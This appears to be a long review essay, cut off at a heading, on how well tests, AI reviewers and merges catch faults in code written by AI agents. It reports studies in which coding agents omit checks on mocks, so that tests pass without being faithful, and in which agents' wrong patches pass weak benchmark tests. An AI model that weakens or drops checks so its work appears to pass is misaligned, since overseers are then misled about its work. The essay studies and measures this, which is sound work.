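Many tests can't use the real version of everything a program depends on. A test of a payment function should not charge a real card, so it replaces the bank with a mock object, a stand-in that gives prepared responses. The test can then check both what the program returned and how it used the mock.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment function that may ask the bank to authorise a charge up to three times, but should retry only after a timeout. In the test, the mock bank times out on the first call and approves the second. A faulty version ignores the approval and calls the bank a third time. It still reports success, so a test that checks only the result will pass. Unless the test also checks that the function called the bank exactly twice, the bug can go undetected and customers may face a second authorisation.

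Ning and colleagues built 165 tasks from Java and Python projects by removing the mock objects from complete tests, along with the mocks' prepared responses and the checks on how the program used them. AI systems then had to fill the gaps. When the model DeepSeek-v4-pro worked alone, 44% of its Java tests ran and passed, compared with 71% to 89% for three coding agents running the same model.

However, the agents did not restore the checks more faithfully. On Python, the model alone reproduced 72% of the reference checks on mocks, while the agents reproduced 37% to 47%. mini-SWE-agent had the highest pass rate for Python tests, at 96%, but reproduced the fewest checks. More time helped the agents produce more tests that ran, but did not make the mocks more faithful. A likely reason is that agents run and revise their tests until they pass, and leaving out a check cannot make a test fail.

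These figures show that agents omitted or altered many checks, but not that they did so to make the tests pass. The reason makes little difference to a team that sees only that the tests passed. The comparison was strict, counting a check as a mismatch if its argument or call count differed from the reference, even if a developer might have accepted it.

### Wrong patches that pass

Tests written by human developers also let wrong code through, as the benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows. In each of its 500 tasks, taken from real Python projects, an agent receives the code and a description of a problem, then writes a patch. A task counts as solved if the patch passes the project's tests, including those the developers added with their own fix. The developers wrote those added tests to confirm that one fix, so the tests may not distinguish other correct fixes from incorrect ones.

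*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a PostgreSQL database program. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Their test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches from AI agents passed without the conversion, though they would fail on a password stored as a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports another Django task in which an incomplete patch passed because the tests checked a function's immediate output but not the later code that used it to process web addresses.

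The SWE-ABS method strengthens such tests in two stages. It first has a model write new tests from the issue, the developers' fix and the developers' tests. The model loosens any new test that depends on incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program analysis then finds the nearby lines that affect the fix or depend on it, and the model adds tests for any of those lines no test has yet run.

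The second stage uses mutants, which here are altered versions of the developers' fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the fix. The model then writes another test to catch any wrong mutant that passes the new tests, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent mutant. Before either kind of strengthening, the tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for the lines that no test had run raised this only to 198, while the mutants raised it to 251.

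The 30 agents ranked highest at the end of 2025 had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. When Yu and colleagues applied the stronger tests, 2,184 of these patches (19.8%) failed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted the published results for all 39 agents and found that 2,682 of the 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests (18.6%) failed the stronger ones. The original tests were no better on SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark. On a sample of its tasks, the stronger tests lowered the agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

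### When a stronger test asks for too much

Some of the rejected patches may be correct. The new tests come from one particular fix, and a test can require behavior that the fix happens to have but the issue didn't specify. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53, and corrected them before calculating the 19.8%. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or about 15% of the total.

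Shen and colleagues found more cases when they rechecked 90 Django patches. The stronger tests had rejected 60 of these, and the researchers reclassified eight of the 60 as correct. Seven had failed because the test demanded an unstated detail, such as the name of a helper function, and the eighth because the test was broken. The researchers also found three wrong patches that the stronger tests had accepted, which brought the number of wrong patches to 55. For 32 of those, an AI model judged that the issue might not require the behaviour that the failing test checked.

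If those proportions held across the whole benchmark, only about 7% of passing patches would clearly break the stated request. That is a rough guess from a small sample of one project's patches, and it may be too lenient because issues rarely list everything users need. A crash on a numeric password is a bug for users who have one, even if nobody mentioned it in the issue. The share of patches counted as wrong therefore depends heavily on how much a team expects an agent to infer, which is another instance of the oracle problem.

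The same problem affects attempts to grade tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) grades tests by whether they accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. It labels patches as correct or incorrect by running the official tests of existing benchmarks. If a wrong patch passes those tests, it is labelled correct, and a better test that rejects it gets a lower score.

### Mutation testing

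Teams without a reference fix can still use mutation testing to measure how sensitive their tests are. It makes small changes to the program and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails. If it survives, either the tests are missing a check or the change did not affect the program's behaviour. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave like the original.

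Suppose the discount rule correctly uses `>=`, and the tests use only orders of €50 and €150. A mutant with `>` passes both tests, which shows that no test covers an order of exactly €100. Coverage would not reveal this gap, since the two tests already run every line.

If the program is wrong from the start, a test that repeats its error can improve the mutation score. The faulty discount rule uses `>`, and one of its mutants uses `>=`, which is what the shop asked for. The copied assertion expects €100, but this mutant returns €90, so the test fails on the correct version, which counts as killing the mutant and raises the score. Mutation testing can show whether the tests would notice a change in behaviour, but not whether the original behaviour was right.

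In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tested mutation scores and coverage on AI-written code. They used the same five models as the earlier experiment and collected 6,066 faulty programs, each of which misbehaved on fewer than a quarter of the available tests. From a pool of AI-written tests, they repeatedly drew sets that matched the whole pool's mutation score, its line coverage or its coverage of branches (alternative paths through the code). The sets matched on mutation score made the faulty programs misbehave in 32% of cases, compared with 33% for line coverage and 39% for branch coverage. But the sets detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because their assertions expected the wrong values. The high mutation scores were therefore a poor sign that the tests would catch real bugs.

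The researchers then kept the inputs that had triggered faults, hid the code and had a model write new expected values from the task description. For the sets chosen by mutation score, detection rose in almost every combination of model and benchmark, in the best case from 1% to nearly 29%. But the average gain was only about 6.6 percentage points, and Hamidi and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the assertions.

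### Executable specifications

An executable specification gives people something short enough to check. It states the required behaviour in ordinary language, in a form that a program can run as a test. In Gherkin, a common format for this, the discount rule could read:

```gherkin
Given a basket worth €100
When the customer checks out
Then the price is €90
```

Programmers or agents connect each line to test code that fills the basket, completes the purchase and compares the price with the expected €90. That figure comes from the request, and the person who made the request can confirm it before any code exists.

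The connecting code can still be inadequate. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents Gherkin specifications from eight open-source projects and the functions that the tests would need to call, but hid the code that implemented the required behaviour. They then ran the resulting tests on the real program and on mutants, which are copies of the program with small deliberate changes. OpenAI's Codex with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the most passing tests, at 82.8% of 2,051 specifications. Its test passed and also caught every mutant that the developers' own test caught for only 33.8% of the specifications, and no setup exceeded 35.9%.

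That standard is demanding, since missing one mutant among a hundred counts as failure. Codex's passing tests killed 91% of the developers' mutants on average. But even if a test needed to kill only 95% of them, the success rate would be 53.9%. Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-6 Sol made the tests almost five times as expensive to generate, but the share that killed every mutant fell slightly, to 31.3%.

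In between 90% and 99% of the tests that passed but were incomplete, the gap was where the specification left the starting conditions ambiguous or didn't state the expected result. If the last line of the discount example were "Then the customer gets the discount", a test could pass by checking that a discount appears on the receipt, whatever the amount. Qi and colleagues point out that a specification can pass even when the code behind every line is empty, because then no line can fail.

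The format also doesn't protect against the original misreading. If the coding agent writes the specification itself and takes "€100 or more" to mean "more than €100", the price in the last line will be €100 and the check will pass as before. But the shop's owner would have a fair chance of spotting the mistake, because the wrong price now appears in a sentence they can read without knowing how to program.

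## What AI reviewers miss and when a different model helps

Once a change has passed its tests, a review agent reads it. Teams usually want this reviewer to be independent of the agent that wrote the code, but it can be independent in one respect and not in another. The two agents can share a conversation, a model or evidence. The conversation is the session in which the author discussed and worked on the task. Agents that share a model also share its typical misreadings and gaps in knowledge. The evidence is everything the two agents consult to decide what the code should do, such as the request, the author's summary or the result of running the program.

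In the discount example, a fresh session of the coding agent's own model may misread "€100 or more" the same way the agent did, even though it hasn't seen the agent's reasoning. A model from another company may be less likely to misread the phrase, but that won't help if it sees only the code and a summary that says "more than €100", because the code matches the summary.

### Wrong patches that reviewers accept

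Reviewers with a fresh session and good evidence still let many defects through. Shen and colleagues used the 90 Django patches they had rechecked, 55 wrong and 35 correct, to test three Anthropic models as reviewers (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5). Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewers received the issue and the project's code, and could run commands and write their own tests. They had no access to the stronger tests, the official fix or the internet. Their instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

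| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort | Correct patches rejected at low / medium / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches (the false-success rate), while most rejected few correct ones (the false-alarm rate). More effort reduced the false-success rate in all three models, but for Opus nearly all of the reduction came between low and medium effort. Some low-effort reviews involved hardly any checking. Whenever a model skipped its thinking step, it accepted the patch, and Opus accepted six wrong patches this way.

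How much wrong code gets past such a reviewer also depends on how much wrong code arrives. If w is the share of incoming patches that are wrong, f the false-success rate and a the false-alarm rate, then the share of accepted patches that are wrong is:

wf / (wf + (1 − w)(1 − a))

The researchers found that stronger tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests, so 167 of every 1,000 such patches would be wrong. Opus at medium effort would accept about 79 of these and about 785 of the 833 correct ones, so the share of wrong patches would fall from 16.7% before review to 9.1% among those accepted. Opus at high effort, the best setting, would lower it to 8.8%, and Haiku at low effort, the worst, to only 14.3%. Opus at medium effort would also reject about 48 correct patches, roughly a third of all its rejections, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only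 two false alarms. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, a third of those that Opus accepted at medium effort would be wrong.

A second reviewer from the same family would help less than these rates suggest. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort accepted the same 21 of the 55 wrong patches. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 13. A second review by the same model may add even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it changed none of its verdicts.

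Across the nine settings, reviewers accepted 290 wrong patches, and in 111 of those cases their written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. The reviewer may have underrated the defect, or it may have decided, perhaps rightly, that the issue did not require the missing behaviour. A pipeline that passes on only the verdict would lose the description of the defect.

The second explanation is plausible because the failing tests for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may be too strict. Opus at medium effort accepted nine of the other 23, or 39%. On the six patches where the issue clearly required the tested behaviour, it accepted one. The reviewers may therefore be better than the table suggests, but six patches are too few to show how much better. On the 23 patches alone, Shen and colleagues could no longer show that high effort beat low effort for any model.

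Claude models also sorted the issues and coded the feedback, and no person checked that work. Only the Opus part of the experiment followed a preregistered plan. Zax Shen, the lead author, develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI review every change, and another of the three authors belongs to the same organisation. They have an interest in the subject, although false-success rates of 45% and above do little to promote it.

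Given only the issue text, Opus could reproduce 67% of the lines in the official fixes that did not appear in that text, so it had probably seen many of these fixes in training. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches on issues whose fix it fully remembered, compared with 27% on the others. It may have compared those patches with the remembered fix instead of checking them against the issue, or those issues may have been harder to review. A company's private code has no published fix to remember, so the rates there could be quite different.

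### What a reviewer loses without the conversation

None of these reviewers saw the author's conversation, and there is good reason to keep it from them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge the same code and other actions either in the model's own earlier turn, as if it had just produced them, or in a user message in a new session. The models more often failed to report incorrect or risky actions when those actions appeared in their own turn. Just telling a model that the action came from the same model did not have this effect. This suggests a team can avoid this particular bias by starting a new session with the same model.

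The benefit of a new session may be small in practice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model look for planted errors in work it had produced, either in the original session or in a new one. New sessions scored 28.6% and original sessions 27.1% on a measure that combines errors found with false reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewer in the new session also did not see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting a new session. Asking for a second review in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%.

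A reviewer that never sees the conversation also misses whatever the people and agents agreed in it. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) measured this effect on design documents, the written plans that agents later turn into code. The title refers to a Google plugin in which a long drafting session (the elephant) produces a document and fresh sessions (the goldfish) review it. Farrag took 47 public documents, planted nine defects in each, and paired each with a scripted conversation between a developer and an agent. Fresh sessions of the same Opus model reviewed every document three times with the conversation and three times without it.

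| Kind of defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| The document omits an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts a requirement found only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The defect is visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

In one contradiction, the developer had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document said five minutes. Someone reading only the document would have no reason to object. The 0.2% figure is low by design, because Farrag discarded any contradiction that a reviewer could find without the conversation. The omitted decisions are more informative because Farrag did not filter them this way. Reviewers without the conversation could sometimes guess that something was missing, but they found about one more omitted decision per document when they had it.

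The reviewer found defects that were visible in the document almost as well when it also had the conversation. This doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues, because Farrag's reviewer had not written the design and was only told to treat the conversation as its own. The scripted conversations were also tidier than real ones, with each decision stated clearly and never reversed. Length did not seem to be much of a problem, since the reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions on 15 documents with conversations of around 10,000 words.

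More stages of review did not make up for the missing conversation. Google's plugin runs five stages with several reviewers and combines their reports. Without the conversation, it found 44.9% of the planted defects in about nine minutes, while one fresh reviewer found 50.4% in under two. Pooling three separate reviews by that reviewer raised the figure to 54.4% and still took less time than the plugin, but it left the developer with about 69 findings to read, many of them duplicates.

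For the discount rule, a team would therefore want to hide the coding agent's reasoning from the reviewer but pass on the shop owner's decisions. If the owner told the agent in the chat that an order of exactly €100 qualifies, and the pull request reads only "10% off large orders", a fresh reviewer cannot know the limit. Farrag suggests giving reviewers a short record of decisions instead of the whole conversation, but did not test this.

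### Do models favour their own code?

A different model may also help because a model may judge its own work too leniently, even in a fresh session. Models have shown this bias in other fields. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions, and each favoured its own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in models that scored image captions, and signs that some also favoured other models from their own family.

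The evidence that models recognize their own output is much weaker for code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had five models solve short Python exercises and then asked each whether a given solution was its own. Accuracy, corrected for how readily each model said yes, was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. When shown two solutions and asked to pick their own, most models tended to choose the longer one.

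The researchers then had models choose the better of two unlabelled solutions, one of them their own. A model may prefer its own solution because that solution is better, so they compared its choices with those of a third model on the same pairs. The only clear case of self-preference was Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while the third model chose Haiku's 63% of the time. When a program stripped out comments, descriptions and type annotations and gave the variables neutral names, the figures fell to 48% and 49%. Haiku seems to favour well-documented code, whoever wrote it. When it judged two other models' solutions and only one had a description, it chose the one with the description 76% of the time.

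Most of these models were small, and their solutions averaged no more than 20 lines, so a stronger model reviewing a large change could behave differently. On real projects, review bots show no obvious leniency toward their own product's coding agent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that three of four bots left about 60% more comments on pull requests from that agent than on others, although comment counts don't show what a bot would approve.

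Two copies of a model may have the same gaps in their knowledge, which can make the second copy miss a defect whether or not it recognises the code as its own. This is a stronger reason to change vendors for code review than self-preference, which is a poor one.

### A different model or a better one?

Changing the reviewer's model usually also changes how good the reviewer is. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every author-reviewer pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the author's draft, could not run code, and had to return a final program. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

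| Author | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Pairing models from the two vendors produced both the largest gain and the only loss. Claude repaired 26 of Codex's failing programs and broke five that worked. Codex repaired three of Claude's and broke 13. Codex could repair at most ten programs, because Claude's other 106 already worked. In one case it replaced a correct method with its own rewrite, which failed.

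Much of the gain for Codex's drafts came from having any second look. Codex's reviews of its own drafts added 15 passing programs, and Claude's reviews added 21. Codex's reviews did not improve Claude's work, and no pairing beat Claude working alone. The simplest explanation is that Claude was the stronger programmer in this experiment, but Xiang and colleagues say their design cannot separate this from the effect of the pairing itself.

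A review agent that only comments can't break working code, but the code's author may break it by acting on bad comments. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), GitHub's Copilot reviewed pull requests written for an experiment on repairing rule violations, and two Claude models responded to its comments. When the pull requests had nothing to fix, both models still edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

Song's main experiment is closer to ordinary review because the reviewers only reported errors. They reviewed 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, divided equally between Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each piece. Claude reviewed the work under four conditions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models reviewed it both with and without the original request. The experiment included 900 review sessions.

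One fresh Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the 150 errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, because it missed different errors than Claude did, or both. The GPT-5.4 review in the mixed pair found 64 errors by itself, the same number as the two Claude reviews found together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces of work for which every session had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that could be due to chance.

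To separate these explanations, a study would need two models that review equally well, each checking its own work and the other's. If the models then found more errors when checking each other's work, the advantage would have to come from their differences. Song used work from only one author model, and the outside reviewers differed in strength as well as origin. Xiang and colleagues had models review each other's work, but the models were of unequal strength.

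Even models from different vendors missed many of the same errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 of the 150 errors (43%), more than the 36% expected if their misses were independent. The errors they found overlapped somewhat less than those found by two sessions of the same model. A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46% of the errors that either found, compared with 52% for two Claude reviews. A different model was not always a better reviewer. With the original request, the small Gemini model scored 24.0% on the combined measure, below the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session.

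The results on code do not support the advice, since fresh Claude sessions scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 at most 37.2%. GPT-5.4's advantage came from the tutorials, where it scored 42.1% against Claude's 24.5%. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, so they are only a hint that an outside reviewer may be more useful for documents.

The records are also imperfect. Song excluded one run of 30 self-reviews because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so they might not be genuine model output. Song also left out 14 failed sessions. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check against. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by comparing their words with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so Claude may have been credited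 with fewer errors than it found. The headline result is the highest from that mixed pairing, and other runs of it found as few as 44.7% of the errors. Pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

### Rules that reviewers don't know

Some code is wrong only because it breaks a rule that the code doesn't mention. Zietsman (2026) studied such bugs in three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug each. AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification. For comparison, Zietsman wrote an executable specification for each function and ran it as a test.

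The bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as an error in the leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them every time. The second experiment used conventions from particular industries. At first the functions' descriptions stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. After Zietsman replaced these with neutral descriptions, Claude still found three of the five bugs every time and a fourth in four of five reviews. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimated interest rates between two dates with a method that bond markets don't use. In all five reviews, Claude raised a separate concern about sorting and declared the calculation correct.

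The third experiment used four reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which also runs on a Claude model. One function calculated how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. International rules require 30 minutes' worth for jets and 45 for aircraft with piston engines, but the function swapped the two figures. Gemini found the mistake in all five of its reviews. The other three reviewers missed it every time, and Claude confidently stated the swapped figures as the official rule in each review. A team with Claude as both author and reviewer would have missed this bug even if it had added Codex as a second reviewer, but would have caught it by adding Gemini.

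Another function checked the order of diagnosis codes in medical records. Under American medical coding guidelines, a code for an external cause, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis. The function broke this rule, and all four models missed the error in all 20 reviews. Switching vendors among the four would not have helped, but adding a sentence that stated the rule might have.

Zietsman's specifications caught every bug in all three experiments, but someone who knew where the bugs were wrote the specifications, so this result was close to guaranteed. The experiments are also tiny and use examples chosen to test the hypothesis, so they can't show how common such bugs are. They do show that the two remedies work on different problems. According to Zietsman, using different models makes their errors less correlated, while writing a specification removes the circularity.

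*Fixed or Deleted?* offers a little support. A general Copilot review of the paper's 25 defective pull requests did not significantly change how often the coding models repaired the violations, but feedback from another tool did. The two workflows differed in other ways, so the kind of feedback may not fully explain the difference.

### Should the reviewer come from another vendor?

Some products already follow the advice to use another vendor's model. GitHub's command-line coding tool includes a reviewer called Rubber Duck that uses a model from a different family to give a second opinion. In GitHub's tests, adding this reviewer to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse arrangement, in which a Claude model reviews a GPT model's work. The published results compare Sonnet plus Rubber Duck with Sonnet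 and Opus working alone, so they don't show how much of the gain came from using a different vendor's model and how much from adding a second review. The experiment by Xiang and colleagues suggests that the two arrangements may not be equally useful.

CrossAudit, another tool, refuses to run if the author and the reviewer are declared as coming from the same vendor. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how well cross-vendor review works on short Python functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written. All had passed the tests that Haiku could see, but 110 failed hidden tests. A single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 10.7% of these defective functions. Eight reviews together blocked 30.0%, along with 16.0% of a sample of correct functions.

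Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reviewer from the author's own vendor, blocked only four of the 110 defective functions in eight reviews, while the OpenAI model blocked 33. This isn't strong support for CrossAudit's rule, because Sonnet was less likely to block any function and stopped only five of the 150 correct ones. When Dong also counted problems the reviewers hadn't graded as serious enough to block the change, Sonnet flagged 59% of the defective functions and the OpenAI model 35%, though Sonnet also flagged more of the correct ones. The two models also ran with different settings, and Sonnet's made its eight reviews nearly identical, so repeating them could add little. Dong therefore doesn't treat the result as a measure of which model is better at finding defects.

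The reviewer's instructions also mattered. When Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of the 56 defective functions in a single review, up from 10. It also seemed to flag more correct functions, and Dong could not show that the final code improved. Still, a team can try adding a sentence like this before paying for a second vendor.

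Reviewers from three model families missed the same 57 of the 110 defective functions in every review. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57 cases, the task description did not make clear what behavior the hidden test required. No person checked those ratings, and reviewers did flag some other unclear cases. But if the ratings are roughly right, most of the missed defects came from unclear requests, and a different reviewer could at best have noticed the ambiguity and asked about it.

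When two reviewers are of similar strength, it is therefore sensible to choose the one from another vendor. The evidence is modest but fairly consistent: overlap was lower in Song's experiment, Gemini succeeded with the fuel rule, and Pogorelec reports a small gain on the ReviewBench benchmark from combining an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one. This evidence doesn't justify replacing a strong reviewer with a weaker one from another vendor, and it gives little reason to expect that two vendors' misses will be independent. The largest differences in these experiments came from what the reviewer could consult. For the discount rule, a second Claude session that has the owner's words "€100 or more" is better placed to find the mistake than any other company's model that has only the code.

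## Changes that work alone and fail when merged

The tests and reviews described so far examine one change at a time. But agents often work on the same repository at once, and two changes that are each correct can break the program together, as the discount rule and the switch from euros to cents did in the web shop.

Overlapping work of this kind is common. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) cites earlier research on 33,596 pull requests from coding agents, about 79% of which were open at the same time as another agent's pull request.

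### Conflicts that Git reports and conflicts it doesn't

Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, combines two branches with a three-way merge. It finds the latest revision that both branches descend from, works out which lines each branch has changed since then, and applies both sets of edits. If the branches changed the same lines in different ways, they have a textual conflict, which Git marks and leaves for someone else to resolve.

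Because Git compares only lines of text, it can report false conflicts and miss real ones. *MergirafSemi* (2026), which presents a merge tool that uses the code's structure, gives an example of each. If two developers add unrelated methods at the same spot in a file, Git reports a conflict even though the additions are compatible. If they make incompatible edits to different lines of the same method or class, Git combines them without a warning.

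*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of conflict that can remain after the text merges cleanly. In a build conflict, the combined code fails to compile or fails an automatic analysis. In the deeper kind, the code compiles but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions. Both are semantic conflicts in the broad sense.

Textual conflicts are much easier to count. Subramanian and colleagues repeated 5,936 merges, each between two pull requests that were open at the same time, edited the same source files and were both accepted into the project. Of these merges, 21% produced a textual conflict. Most pairs carry less risk, since only 7% of the 577,045 pairs in the full collection edited any of the same files.

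Looking for shared files is still a poor way to predict conflicts. In a separate sample, 79 of 167 textual conflicts involved pull requests with no edited file in common. A pull request shows what its author changed since its own starting point, while Git compares both branches with an older shared revision. A branch can therefore bring in changes to files that its author never touched. Git can usually try a merge in about 0.02 seconds, so Subramanian and colleagues recommend trying every pair where this takes little computing time. They also stress that a clean result does not show whether the combined code compiles, passes its tests or does what anyone wanted.

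### A list where the caller expects a dictionary

Suppose the shop's main branch contains a function that looks up the prices in an order. It returns a dictionary, a structure from which a program can fetch a value by name. With fixed prices to keep it short, it looks like this:

```python
def find_prices(order):
    return {"mug": 12, "lamp": 40}
```

One agent has the task of letting an order contain the same item at two different prices. A dictionary can hold only one price per name, so the agent changes the function to return a list of pairs:

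```python
def find_prices(order):
    return [("mug", 12), ("lamp", 40)]
```

The agent also updates all the code that calls the function, and every test passes. Meanwhile, another agent starts from the same revision of main and adds a refund function in a different file:

```python
def mug_refund(order):
    return find_prices(order)["mug"]
```

On this agent's branch, `find_prices` still returns a dictionary, so the refund is €12 and the tests pass here too. A reviewer approves each pull request, and Git merges them without a conflict because the changes are in different files. The first customer to return a mug then triggers an error, because `find_prices` now returns a list and Python can't look up an item in a list by name.

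*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a merge that produces wrong results without a crash to alert the team. One agent speeds up price lookups by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and changes the existing update function to delete the old copy whenever a price changes. Another agent, working at the same time, adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes them straight to the database. After the merge, a program looks up a price of 100, the bulk update lowers it to 80, and the next lookup still returns 100. No function has a new name or returns a different type of result. The failure occurs because the first agent introduced a rule that every update must delete the stored copy, and the second agent had no way of knowing about it.

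In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) deliberately provoked the clash between lists and dictionaries. Two Claude agents each wrote half the methods of a small Python class, one told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. When both had full descriptions that named the data structures, the combined classes passed an average of 58% of their tests over 51 tasks. When they had only the methods' names and inputs, the average fell to 25%. A single agent that wrote the whole class scored 89% with the full descriptions and 56% with only the names and inputs.

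The gap between one agent and two overstates how much dividing the work hurts performance, because the single agent had no instruction to prefer either structure and could see the code that sets up the class's data, which the pair could not.

In a second part of the experiment, a third agent had to combine two halves of a class that the pair had written from the bare method names. When it was given the full description, its classes passed 89% of their tests. An automatically generated list of the conflicts between the halves did not help, whether or not the agent also had the description. The agent may simply have rewritten much of the class, but the result is still a reason to give a merge agent the original requests and not just a list of conflicts.

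### Two agents with separate requests

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark for studying agents that work for different developers. It contains 155 pairs of tasks in real open-source projects. Both agents start from the same revision, and each receives one task from the pair. One task in each pair comes from SWE-bench Pro, and the researchers or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other.

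In the 70 complementary pairs, the two changes must agree on an interface, such as whether a lookup function returns a list or a dictionary. In the 85 contradictory pairs, the requests call for different edits to the same code, but one program can still satisfy both. For example, one request tightens the rules that a function in the automation tool Ansible uses to validate variable names, and the other makes the function accept names that contain dots. The reference solutions fail when simply combined, but a version that applies the stricter rules to each part of a dotted name satisfies both.

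The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The table shows how often the final program met both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% |
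| Two agents at once, with messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, with the best messaging setup | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |

Six other setups with cheaper, openly available models showed the same pattern. Average success fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory pairs of requests, and from 72% to 53% on complementary pairs, when the two requests went to separate agents unaware of each other instead of to one agent.

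When two Opus agents could run the hidden tests for their own requests, each passed them on 98% of the contradictory pairs, but the merged program met both requests on only 38%. A single agent with both sets of tests succeeded on 98%, so weak programming doesn't explain the fall.

The larger fall, from 62% to 16%, is less worrying than it looks. In 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs with parallel agents, both changes passed their own tests but no combination of them worked. Git reported a textual conflict in 98% of those cases, so the team would have had a warning. On complementary pairs, 53% of the failures were semantic conflicts, which can go unnoticed because the changes merge cleanly. The merged code then broke because the two halves used different names, inputs or data structures.

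A warning helps only if whoever resolves the conflict does it well. The researchers counted a pair as a success if any of three methods produced a working program: applying both edits, a Git merge, or an AI model trained to resolve conflicts. That model had only half a billion parameters and added few successes for Opus. A strong merge agent given both requests might do much better, since a single Opus agent with both requests succeeded on 62% of these pairs.

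Having the agents take turns recovered most of the loss and cost about as much as having them work in parallel, but it gave up the time that parallel work saves. In 23% of handovers on contradictory tasks, the second agent also removed at least half the lines that the first had added. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the rate of such deletions across all tasks from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the previous agent's work for a failed attempt at their own task.

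### Why messages often don't help

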